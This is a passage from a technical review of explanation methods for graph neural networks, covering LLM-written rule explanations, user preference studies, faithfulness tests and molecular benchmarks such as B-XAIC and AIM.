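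4. **Correct the rule.** The program runs the function and sends the mistakes back to the language model, which suggests a change and rewrites the code. This stops when the function reaches 95% accuracy on nodes set aside for checking, or after five rounds.
5. **Translate the rule.** The language model puts the code into words. A node belongs to the class if it satisfies the rule of at least one exemplar.

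As an example of step 2, suppose node A appears on ten lists, B appears on eight of the same ten, and C appears on three others. The program chooses A and then C, because B would add no new lists.

In step 3, the language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) receives each node's features and the share of surrounding nodes that the GNN assigns to each class, calculated separately for nodes one step away, two steps away and so on. Because the prompt contains these shares instead of a drawing or a list of edges, it stays short even when a node has thousands of neighbours, and the rules can use proportions.

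One published example is about Cora papers on rule learning, a branch of machine learning that extracts if–then rules from data. The code uses two exemplars and gives points for three conditions.

| Condition | Points | First exemplar | Second exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's text contains | 0.5 | "ILP", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space" | "logic program", "inductive logic programming" or "ilp" |
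| Share of papers one step away that are about rule learning | 0.3 | more than 80% | more than 70% |
| Share of papers two steps away that are about rule learning | 0.2 | more than 80% | more than 50% |

A paper needs 0.5 points from either exemplar, which it can get by containing any one of the listed terms or by meeting both conditions about surrounding papers. The translated version lists only three terms ("hypothesis space", "meta-knowledge" and "inductive logic programming"), any one of which is enough. Under this version, a paper also qualifies when "a large majority" of the papers one and two steps away belong to the class.

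This translation, a single sentence in the original, is much easier to read than a drawing of several hundred papers. But a neighbouring paper is "about rule learning" here if the GNN gives it that label, so applying the rule to a new paper requires running the GNN on its neighbours.

The fidelity of the rules ranged from 0.78 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, to 0.93 on BA-Shapes, far above that of the older methods that failed on large graphs. A competing method that answered "yes" every time scored 0.50, so the test sets seem to have contained equal numbers of nodes inside and outside each class. On WikiCS, when a rule placed an article in a class, the GNN agreed 98% of the time, so the rules are fairly safe to trust when they apply. But they found only 58% of the articles that the GNN put in each class, which leaves many predictions unexplained.

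Armgaan and colleagues did not test a rule as simple as "the same class as most of its neighbours", which might also score well on citation networks because neighbouring papers usually share a label.

Armgaan and colleagues did find a case where a rule revealed an error by the GNN. In data from a question-and-answer website, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. When they checked the GNN's labels, they found that it had mislabelled many of the active neighbours as inactive. A language model that merely guessed what inactive users are like would have been unlikely to produce this rule.

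The other half of the same rule is grammatical, but it requires a user's features to closely match "the exemplar node 11757", which means nothing to a reader who doesn't have that node's data.

### Sixty people choose between text and drawing

Armgaan and colleagues also ran the largest direct comparison of the two formats. Their 60 participants had backgrounds in computer science or engineering and knew at least basic machine learning, and some were researchers who work on graphs. Each participant chose five times between a text and a subgraph that explained the same class.

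GnnXemplar's texts normally mention features such as keywords, which a subgraph can't easily show. To make the comparison fair, Armgaan and colleagues generated the survey texts without feature information, so both formats described only the graph's structure.

| Question | Data | Chose text | Chose subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cora | 43 | 17 |
| 2 | Question-and-answer website | 41 | 19 |
| 3 | Question-and-answer website, with a small subgraph | 36 | 24 |
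| 4 | BA-Shapes | 42 | 18 |
| 5 | BA-Shapes | 38 | 22 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **100** |

Of the 60 participants, 45 chose text more often and 15 chose the subgraph more often, so the result doesn't come from just a few people. The preference for text was significant on every question except the third ($p = 0.08$). Armgaan and colleagues had picked a small, simple subgraph for that question to check that people weren't choosing text automatically.

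There is little evidence that people like small drawings as much as text. Of the 60 people, 36 still preferred text and 24 preferred the drawing. Text's 60% share is lower than the 68% it received on the other four questions, but with so few people, a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

The two formats also differed in content, even with the features removed. A text can state a condition that applies to every node in a class, such as "at least six neighbours outside any house", while a subgraph shows one or a few examples. Before each choice, the survey asked participants to consider whether the explanation would hold for all nodes of the class, which probably favoured text.

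The study measured only preference. The welcome page told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and nobody had to use either explanation to work out how the GNN would label a new node. We don't know whether participants understood the rule correctly when they made the 200 choices for text.

### Ratings that say little about the writing

*From Nodes to Narratives* presents a method for graphs whose nodes contain text. A small network converts the GNN's vector for each node into a form that a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, can process alongside ordinary words. The language model then summarises each neighbour in one sentence and answers "yes" or "no" on whether that neighbour supports the prediction. The nodes with a "yes" form the explanation.

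The method's inventors themselves rated its explanations and GNNExplainer's on the same eight qualities that Cedro and Martens used. On the citation network, the new method scored higher on seven of the eight, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. On the Amazon products, it scored higher on three and lower on five, and no difference exceeded 0.3 points.

These mixed results don't show whether written explanations are easier to use than drawn ones, because for both methods the judges apparently received a list of the selected nodes' texts, without the sentences the language model had written. On the citation network, the new method selected about two nodes on average and GNNExplainer about 18, so the study mainly compared short lists with long ones. The difference in length would also have made it easy to guess which method produced each list.

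*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) describes each class by its most important features. It applies integrated gradients, the method that averages slopes, to ten varied nodes per class and ranks the features by average score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turns the top 15 features into a rule of two or three sentences and revises it once. For reinforcement learning papers in Cora, for example, the rule includes the words "reward", "policy" and "agent".

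Good evidence supports the ranking. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature that nearly always signalled one class and retrained the GNN. The artificial feature ranked in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network they tried, and first in nine. But this tests the list of features before the language model receives it.

To evaluate the wording, graduate students and collaborators rated 34 rules from 1 to 5. Average accuracy scores ranged from 4.38 to 4.79 across the five datasets, and 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5. These high ratings provide little information, for several reasons.

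The annotators saw the name of the class, its top five features and the rule. "Accurate" meant that the rule correctly described the class, so they could recognise a good description of reinforcement learning without knowing anything about the GNN. They never saw a deliberately wrong rule, such as one written from shuffled features, so it is unclear what they would have scored low. The highest average accuracy score was for a dataset of photography products. Sahoo and Mishra describe its features as readable in one place and as anonymous numbers in another. If the features were anonymous, the annotators had little except the name of the class to judge the rule by.

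Agreement between annotators was also close to what chance would produce. Sahoo and Mishra emphasise that 86.9% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. If 93% of ratings are 4 or 5, two annotators rating independently will both give a 4 or 5 in about $0.93^2 \approx 86\%$ of cases, and those pairs are always within one point. Statistics that correct for chance were near zero. Sahoo and Mishra reasonably attribute this to the narrow range of scores, but the ratings still can't be used to tell better rules from worse ones.

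### Candidates, recruiters and companies

The surveys so far involved people with technical training. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) of Maastricht University studied the people who would use a GNN that matches job seekers with vacancies. They interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each. All six saw paths in a knowledge graph, a bar chart of important features, and a text that the February 2023 version of ChatGPT had written from the graph.

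The candidates wanted short texts that let them judge a job quickly. The recruiters also preferred text, partly because it gave them arguments for persuading both sides, though they disagreed about how long it should be. The company representatives liked text best at first, but came to prefer graphs after spending some time learning to read them, because a graph showed complex relationships at a glance. They also had more experience with charts from their daily work.

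A study of six people can't show what recruiters or companies in general want, and the researchers had picked examples that looked sensible. But the company representatives' change of mind matters for interpreting the larger survey by Armgaan and colleagues, whose participants spent only seven to ten minutes on the whole task. People may prefer text at first simply because they already know how to read it, and some of the graph's advantage may appear only with practice.

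The texts were also not very good. In the published example, ChatGPT wrote three paragraphs about "user 4119" and "job 147542" that mostly restated which job titles were linked and then repeated this in a summary, so a reader gets the same few edges in a longer form.

*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) summarises a later study that did test decisions, with 30 people, ten from each group. The participants read a CV or a vacancy that the researchers had chosen, then picked the best match from a list of recommendations. They did this twice, in random order, once with real explanations from a GNN and once with random ones. They could switch the text, the bar chart and the graph on or off.

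Candidates and recruiters again strongly preferred text, while company representatives were more divided. People rated real explanations slightly higher than random ones for usefulness, trust and transparency, but the differences were not significant. They chose the correct match less often with real explanations than with random ones.

Schellingerhout offers two reasons. Participants mostly applied their own reasoning and ignored the explanations, so the only effect a real explanation could have was to hinder them when it conflicted with that reasoning. Text also makes differences in size harder to see. If the GNN gives one connection a weight of 0.7 and another 0.2, a language model may call them "moderately high" and "fairly low", and readers overlook the difference. A bar chart would show one bar more than three times as long as the other.

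The drop in correct choices should be treated with caution because the summary gives neither its size nor a significance test. The recommender also relied on a low-quality public dataset, and an accurate explanation of a poor recommendation can lead people to the wrong job. All three formats were available together, so the study can't show whether text alone would have done better or worse than a graph alone. It does show that people can strongly prefer a format that doesn't improve their decisions. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, the format that people preferred also wasn't always the more useful one.

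Participants in the job study were also confused when an explanation mentioned something that wasn't in the CV, such as work experience stored elsewhere in the data. These facts were real, but readers couldn't tell them from invented ones. Linking each claim in a text to the CV line or graph edge it came from would help with both problems.

### Reasons that the language model adds

GraphXAIN's texts contradict each other, which a reader who saw only one explanation would not notice. For player 57, whose predicted salary was high, GPT-4o wrote that small forwards often earn more. For player 379, whose predicted salary was low, it wrote that being a small forward is less often associated with a high salary. In a second text about player 379, based on a larger subgraph, it wrote that the position is common among well-paid players.

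The three statements are about basketball players in general, and they can't all be true. GPT-4o seems to have adjusted its account of the sport to suit each text. The feature may still have helped one prediction and hurt the other, because a GNN can use the same feature in opposite directions for different players.

The prompt encourages this by asking the language model to suggest why each feature contributed "in a certain direction" and to draw on outside knowledge. GNNExplainer's feature scores show how important a feature was, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. GPT-4o therefore has to guess the direction, and the easiest guess is the one that fits the prediction. In a text about the film *Amélie*, it listed "narrative charm" among the factors that contributed to the predicted rating, although nothing in the data measures charm.

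Cedro and Martens did not test whether their texts were faithful to the GNN, and they mention invented content as a risk for future work. Survey participants could not have tested this either, so a text that always gives a plausible reason will score well on "convincing" whether or not the reason is real.

Writing an explanation as a story can add something false. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give an example of a good narrative for a model that predicts credit risk. SHAP assigns a contribution to each of five facts about an applicant. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back, and renting a home builds on that shift. SHAP contributions have no order in time, so this sequence is made up, even though the narrative reports the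 direction of every contribution correctly.

One of the measures they propose rewards exactly this quality. It uses perplexity ($P$), which is higher the harder a language model finds a text to predict:

$$\text{continuous structure rate} = \frac{P_{\text{shuffled}} - P_{\text{ordered}}}{P_{\text{ordered}}}.$$

If shuffling the sentences raises the perplexity from 20 to 26, the score is 0.3. A plain list scores close to zero because its sentences make sense in any order. The contributions can also come in any order, so a list describes them more accurately than a story does. Cedro and Martens show that text with no content can score highly on standard measures of text quality. Their own measures assess how much a text resembles a story, and separate tests would be needed to check whether the story is true.

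*From Nodes to Narratives* makes the more general objection that a language model given only a GNN's inputs and predictions can't explain the GNN, because a different model could make the same predictions for different reasons. Its method therefore also gives the language model the GNN's internal vectors, but the results suggest that this doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the GNN lost when the researchers removed the neighbours that the language model had marked.

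| Nodes removed | Amazon products | Cora | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as supporting the prediction | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Marked as opposing the prediction | 3.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

On two of the three datasets, removing the opposing nodes did more harm than removing the supporting ones, although it should have done little harm if the marks were right. The opposing groups may have contained more nodes, which would explain part of this, but the results are a poor basis for telling users that a neighbour counted against a prediction.

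### What running a rule can catch

GnnXemplar has some protection against invented reasons because its program can run the code and compare the results with the GNN's labels, a step GraphXAIN lacks. In a published example from the question-and-answer data, the first version of a rule was too strict, finding only 46% of the nodes it should have covered and wrongly including none. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced a persuasive paragraph recommending that the required share of inactive neighbours rise from 50% to 70%, but this makes the rule even stricter and can't recover any missed nodes. Running the revised code would show that the change hadn't helped.

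But the check applies to the code, and people read the translation. In the rule for rule learning, suppose a paper contains none of the listed terms, 75% of the papers one step away are about rule learning, and so are 55% of those two steps away. The second exemplar gives it 0.5 points, so the code puts it in the class. A reader of the translation would probably leave it out, because 55% is not "a large majority". The code also accepts a paper that mentions only "logic programs", which a reader would probably leave out because the translation omits that term. The code even accepts a paper that contains the word "tailpipe", because it includes the letters "ilp". People can discover this only by reading the code.

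Armgaan and colleagues report fidelity only for the code. Researchers could test both the translation and readers' understanding by asking people to apply the translated rule to new nodes, as suggested earlier for logical rules.

Running the code also can't show that the GNN uses the conditions in the rule. Papers that mention inductive logic programming have many other words in common, and the GNN may rely on those. A language model can draw on its training about such papers, so it could write a sensible rule that matches most of the labels even if the GNN relies on something else. Deleting the phrase from the papers and running the GNN again would be a better test of that condition.

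Some of these failures may become rarer because language models have improved. ChatGPT from February 2023, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are well behind the best models of late 2026, and there are now stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model would probably not recommend a stricter threshold for a rule that is already too strict, and it might translate code more carefully. But no language model can work out from GNNExplainer's scores whether being a small forward raised or lowered a predicted salary, because the scores don't contain that information. Integrated gradients produces positive and negative scores, but GRAFT drops the signs before averaging, so the list of words that Claude receives as typical of a class can include words that count against it. Keeping the signs would be a simple improvement.

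## Can an explanation be readable and still wrong about the model?

An explanation can be clear, agree with what experts know and still misdescribe the model. Suppose that in a set of training molecules, nearly every compound with a nitro group also contains chlorine. The nitro group makes these compounds mutagenic, but a GNN that relies only on chlorine can predict mutagenicity almost as well on this data as one that uses the nitro group. An explanation that highlights the nitro group would make sense to a chemist but misdescribe the chlorine-based GNN.

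| Molecule contains | Correct label | GNN's probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| nitro group and chlorine | mutagenic | 0.95 |
| nitro group only | mutagenic | 0.10 |
| chlorine only | harmless | 0.95 |
| neither | harmless | 0.10 |

For the first molecule, one explainer marks the nitro group and another marks the chlorine. Deleting the chlorine lowers the probability to 0.10, while deleting the nitro group leaves it at 0.95, so marking the chlorine is faithful to the model. A chemist will probably still prefer the nitro group because it is the more plausible explanation. A chemist who believed it might approve a model that misses every mutagenic compound without chlorine.

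An explainer could mark the nitro group for reasons unrelated to the model, such as scoring nitrogen and oxygen atoms highly in any molecule. One way to check is to apply the explainer to a model that has learned nothing and see whether it still marks the group.

### Explaining an untrained model

Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, applied eight explanation methods to models that predict mutagenicity. The models were transformers rather than GNNs, and their input was each molecule written as a line of text in SMILES notation. For each method, the researchers added up the importance assigned to structural alerts, the chemical groups that experts associate with mutagenicity.

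Integrated gradients and SHAP gave the alerts about 20% of the total importance. They gave a similar share when the model had random weights and was right only 52% of the time. A chemist therefore could not have told from the highlighted alerts whether the model had been trained.

The measure is crude because Hartog and colleagues did not divide by the number of atoms in the alert. If three of a molecule's 15 atoms belong to an alert, an explainer that scores all atoms equally gives the alert 20% of the total score. Correcting for size might have separated the trained models from the random one.

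They also found that explanations changed when they wrote the same molecule differently, such as OCC instead of CCO for ethanol. They suspect that the methods mostly reflect how the text is split into symbols. A GNN receives the graph itself, so this cause does not apply.

Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, blame weak models instead. Igor Tetko worked on both papers. They trained a text-based model that recognised functional groups perfectly. Four of five explanation methods gave nearly identical results and highlighted the right groups, while the fifth, Grad-CAM, spread importance over neighbouring atoms. They then trained models to predict mutagenicity and flipped up to half of the training labels. Agreement between the methods weakened gradually, then fell sharply when the model's score dropped to about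 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that a model's quality affects its explanations, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Khasanova and Tetko place the earlier models near the sharp fall, at 0.64 to 0.72. Those figures appear to be accuracies, but the scale Khasanova and Tetko use measures how well a model ranks toxic compounds above harmless ones. On that scale, the earlier pre-trained models scored 0.69 to 0.80.

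Agreement between methods can also be a poor sign that their explanations are correct. Integrated gradients and two closely related methods still agreed when half of the labels were wrong, which left the labels with no information about toxicity. The methods probably agreed because their formulas are similar.

### What explainers miss when the answer is known

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) tested GNN explainers on 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks. In each task, a fixed rule determines both the label and the correct explanation. Depending on the task, the GNN has to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, indole (a two-ring structure), listed patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening, more than four rings, or a ring of more than six atoms.

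The benchmark also tests cases where the pattern is absent. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom matters more than the others, so none should stand out. The table shows average results for explanations that score atoms.

| Explainer | Ranks the right atoms first (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Share of cases without a pattern in which no atom stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 |
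| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GraphMask | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The methods that found the patterns best also tended to highlight something when there was no pattern to find. High scores in the last column are weak evidence of a good explainer, because one that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect 1 there. GraphMask did no better than guessing at finding patterns, so its good results in the edge-removal test on TxGNN may not carry over to molecules.

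Single atoms were the easiest patterns to find and rings the hardest. But the explainers may not be entirely to blame for the rings. In a connected molecule,

$$\text{rings} = \text{bonds} - \text{atoms} + 1.$$

Naphthalene, for example, has 11 bonds between its 10 carbon atoms and therefore two rings. A GNN that adds up its messages could count rings from these two totals without locating any of them, and an explanation that marked the rings would then be wrong about the model.

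The GNN may hardly have learned to detect large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules contain one. If the reported scores are averages weighted by class size, as they appear to be, a model that always answered "no" would score about 92. The GNN scored 93. Proszewska and colleagues argue that near-perfect predictions suggest the GNN follows the right chemistry, which is reasonable for boron but not for large rings.

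The house benchmark has the same weakness. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) gave a trained GCN different parts of the house around a node at the corner of the roof. The GCN predicted the correct label nearly as reliably from the triangle alone or the square alone as from the whole house.

### GNNs that output their own explanations

A self-explaining GNN seems to avoid the problem. One part of it, the extractor $e$, selects a subgraph, and a second part, the classifier $g$, makes the prediction from that subgraph alone:

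$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations in several self-explainable models and in the measures used to test them, even though the classifier in such models receives only the explanation, which makes the explanation look faithful by design.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe how the design can fail completely. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. A self-explaining GNN could solve it like this:

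1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier answers "yes" if it receives the violet node and "no" if it receives the green one.

Every answer is correct, and every explanation is a single green or violet node. Both nodes occur in every graph, so neither can be a reason for the answer. The extractor has already determined the answer and encodes it in the colour of the node it selects. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that five well-known types of self-explaining GNN can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They report that such explanations can also emerge in ordinary training.

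They then trained models to produce explanations of this kind and measured how often standard faithfulness tests rejected the explanations. The ranges cover three types of GNN.

| Test | Red and blue nodes | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Swap the rest of the graph for part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 7–14% |
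| New test, EST | 48–49% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

EST keeps the explanation fixed and allows every kind of change to the rest of the graph. It was the most reliable of the four, but it still failed to reject about half of the bad explanations in two of these datasets. Comparing explanations with human annotations is no more reliable. In another experiment, explanations that closely matched the annotations omitted attributes that the models also relied on.

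Other self-explaining GNNs learn prototypes, which are typical patterns for each class, and compare every new graph with them. Liu, Ma and colleagues masked the most important prototypes in two such models, ProtGNN and PGIB, and found that predictions hardly changed (*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, 2025). Users could therefore study the prototypes carefully and still learn little about how the model treats a class. The researchers were promoting a rival model, but a separate evaluation of ProtGNN, described below, supports the same conclusion.

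When a self-explaining GNN is run again on its own explanation, it should mark the same edges, but it often doesn't. However, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that on data with human annotations, the two explanations differ mostly on edges that people consider unimportant.

### Why deleting parts of a graph is a weak test

Most faithfulness tests delete part of the input and check whether the prediction changes, but the result is hard to interpret when more than one subgraph is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a GNN labels any molecule with a nitro group as mutagenic, and a molecule has two of them. An explanation that marks one nitro group is sufficient, because keeping only that group preserves the prediction. Deleting the group also leaves the prediction unchanged, because the other one remains, so the explanation scores 1 for sufficiency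 and 0 for necessity.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, combine the two scores with the harmonic mean,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sufficiency} \cdot \text{necessity}}{\text{sufficiency} + \text{necessity}},$$

which is zero here. Marking both nitro groups would score 1. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest explanation that determines the class can have zero faithfulness. But a reader who saw both groups marked might think that the model requires two, so the explanation with the perfect score could be the more misleading one.

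Common necessity tests also don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges, because removing the whole explanation gives the same result with or without them. On one dataset, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. A standard necessity score barely changed, from 18 to 21, while their own version, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34.

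They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Some GNNs give a different output for every different neighbourhood, so changing any edge in the neighbourhood alters the output at least slightly. The only perfectly faithful explanation is then the whole neighbourhood, which is unreadable for a large graph.

Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. To avoid this, Janisiów and colleagues developed counterfactual masking, which replaces the removed atoms with realistic fragments. They used it to compare explainers on five molecular properties. Each explainer picked the 10% of atoms that raised the prediction most and, separately, the 10% that lowered it most. The table shows how often masking those atoms moved the prediction in the expected direction.

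| Explainer | Features set to zero | Fragments from a chemical database |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76–84% | 63–76% |
| Integrated gradients | 70–84% | 52–68% |
| GNNExplainer | 55–62% | 52–60% |
| Saliency | 52–63% | 49–53% |
| Random atoms | 50% | 49–50% |

Grad-CAM still did clearly better than chance with realistic replacements, but Saliency did not. Realistic replacements can also change how the methods rank. For inhibitors of the liver enzyme CYP2D6, integrated gradients beat GNNExplainer 76% to 62% when the researchers zeroed the features, but lost 52% to 60% when they replaced the fragments.

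The lower scores may not be more accurate. If an explainer marks one atom in a ring, the database method replaces the whole ring, including the unmarked atoms. The researchers also discarded new molecules in which the explainer scored the replacement as more influential than the original, so the test cases depended partly on the explainer being tested. With a second program for generating fragments, every explainer scored between 49% and 59%. Janisiów and colleagues acknowledge that this program often produces chemically infeasible molecules.

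### A standard set of tests

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, May 2026) proposed AIM, a set of ten scores between 0 and 1. Two compare explanations with known answers. Five concern single predictions: sufficiency, necessity, stability when nodes change, stability when edges change, and consistency between repeated runs. The other three test built-in concepts, such as the prototypes in ProtGNN, by checking whether changing a concept changes the explanations and whether the concepts overlap.

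To test sufficiency, AIM deletes only a random half of the nodes outside the explanation, then checks whether the prediction stays the same. If an explanation marks six atoms in a molecule of 20, each trial keeps those six and about seven others. The result is closer to a real graph than the six atoms alone, though it is still not a real molecule.

Models designed to be interpretable did not give better explanations. On BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset with known motifs, integrated gradients on an ordinary GNN produced explanations that scored 0.51 for overlap with the correct motif, measured as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. ProtGNN, one of the interpretable models, scored 0.33. The interpretable models' explanations also varied from run to run, and altering the models' built-in concepts had little effect on the explanations of single predictions.

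Proszewska and Siddharth used these findings to improve KerGNN, a model that compares parts of the input with small learned graphs. Their version, XGKN, raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.50 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.10 to 0.31 on BAMultiShapes. But the 0.50 came from an explainer built for this kind of model. Three general explainers applied to XGKN scored between 0.10 and 0.16, so a user who relied on one of them would get a very different explanation of the same network.

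AIM also uses whichever cut-off for "important" nodes best matches the known answer, which gives explainers help they would not have in practice. It involves no people, and it leaves out sparsity because short explanations may omit something relevant. This makes sense for measuring faithfulness, but an unreadably long explanation could then score well. The June 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still lists separating faithful explanations from merely plausible ones as an unsolved problem.

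### Should an explanation agree with experts?

*From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* argues that explanations must be chemically or biologically intuitive to influence experiments. A chemist can't plan a synthesis around a highlighted pattern they can't interpret. Expert knowledge also helps check the explainer. If an accurate model predicts a property with a well-understood cause and the explainer highlights something else, the explainer may well be wrong.

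*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) builds this view into a method. Users decide how much weight to give fidelity, stability and familiar motifs. In the chlorine example, a high weight on familiar motifs would push the explanation towards the nitro group, which is the wrong answer.

The opposing view is that an explanation has little value if it only confirms what experts already believe. A surprising one can reveal that the model's predictions depend on chlorine, or point to chemistry that nobody has noticed. Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models*, argue that training an opaque model and then explaining its predictions can uncover relationships between structure and properties. Researchers couldn't make such discoveries if they rejected every explanation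 they didn't expect.

A surprising explanation is stronger evidence of a shortcut when the explainer is more reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and an explainer marks the true cause for 80% of the models of each kind and something irrelevant for the rest. It will give surprising explanations for all 10 shortcut models and for 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of these 28 explanations identify a real shortcut. Chemists therefore have good reason to doubt a surprising explanation, but they should test it before dismissing it. In this case the test is easy, because they only need to replace the chlorine and run the model again.

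*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, offers a way to reconcile the two views by using faithfulness to judge the explanation and plausibility to judge the model. If a faithful explanation looks wrong to a chemist, the model probably has a problem. Faithfulness has to be checked first, because without evidence of it, nobody can tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault.

On the first view, an expert vote, such as the one that favoured SEAL, measures something necessary, but it needs a separate test of faithfulness too. On the second view, the same vote can favour the wrong method. In the chlorine example, experts would always choose the explainer that marks the nitro group over the one that exposes the model's error.

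A study could allow for both views by including some models with a known shortcut, such as using chlorine to predict that a molecule is mutagenic. Chemists would see explanations of several molecules and then predict the model's label for a molecule with chlorine but no nitro group. The correct answer would be "mutagenic", because the model would predict that label. Chemists who had seen the nitro group marked in the explanations would probably answer "harmless", even if they liked the explanations. The study would also need sound models, so that chemists could not do well by distrusting every explanation.
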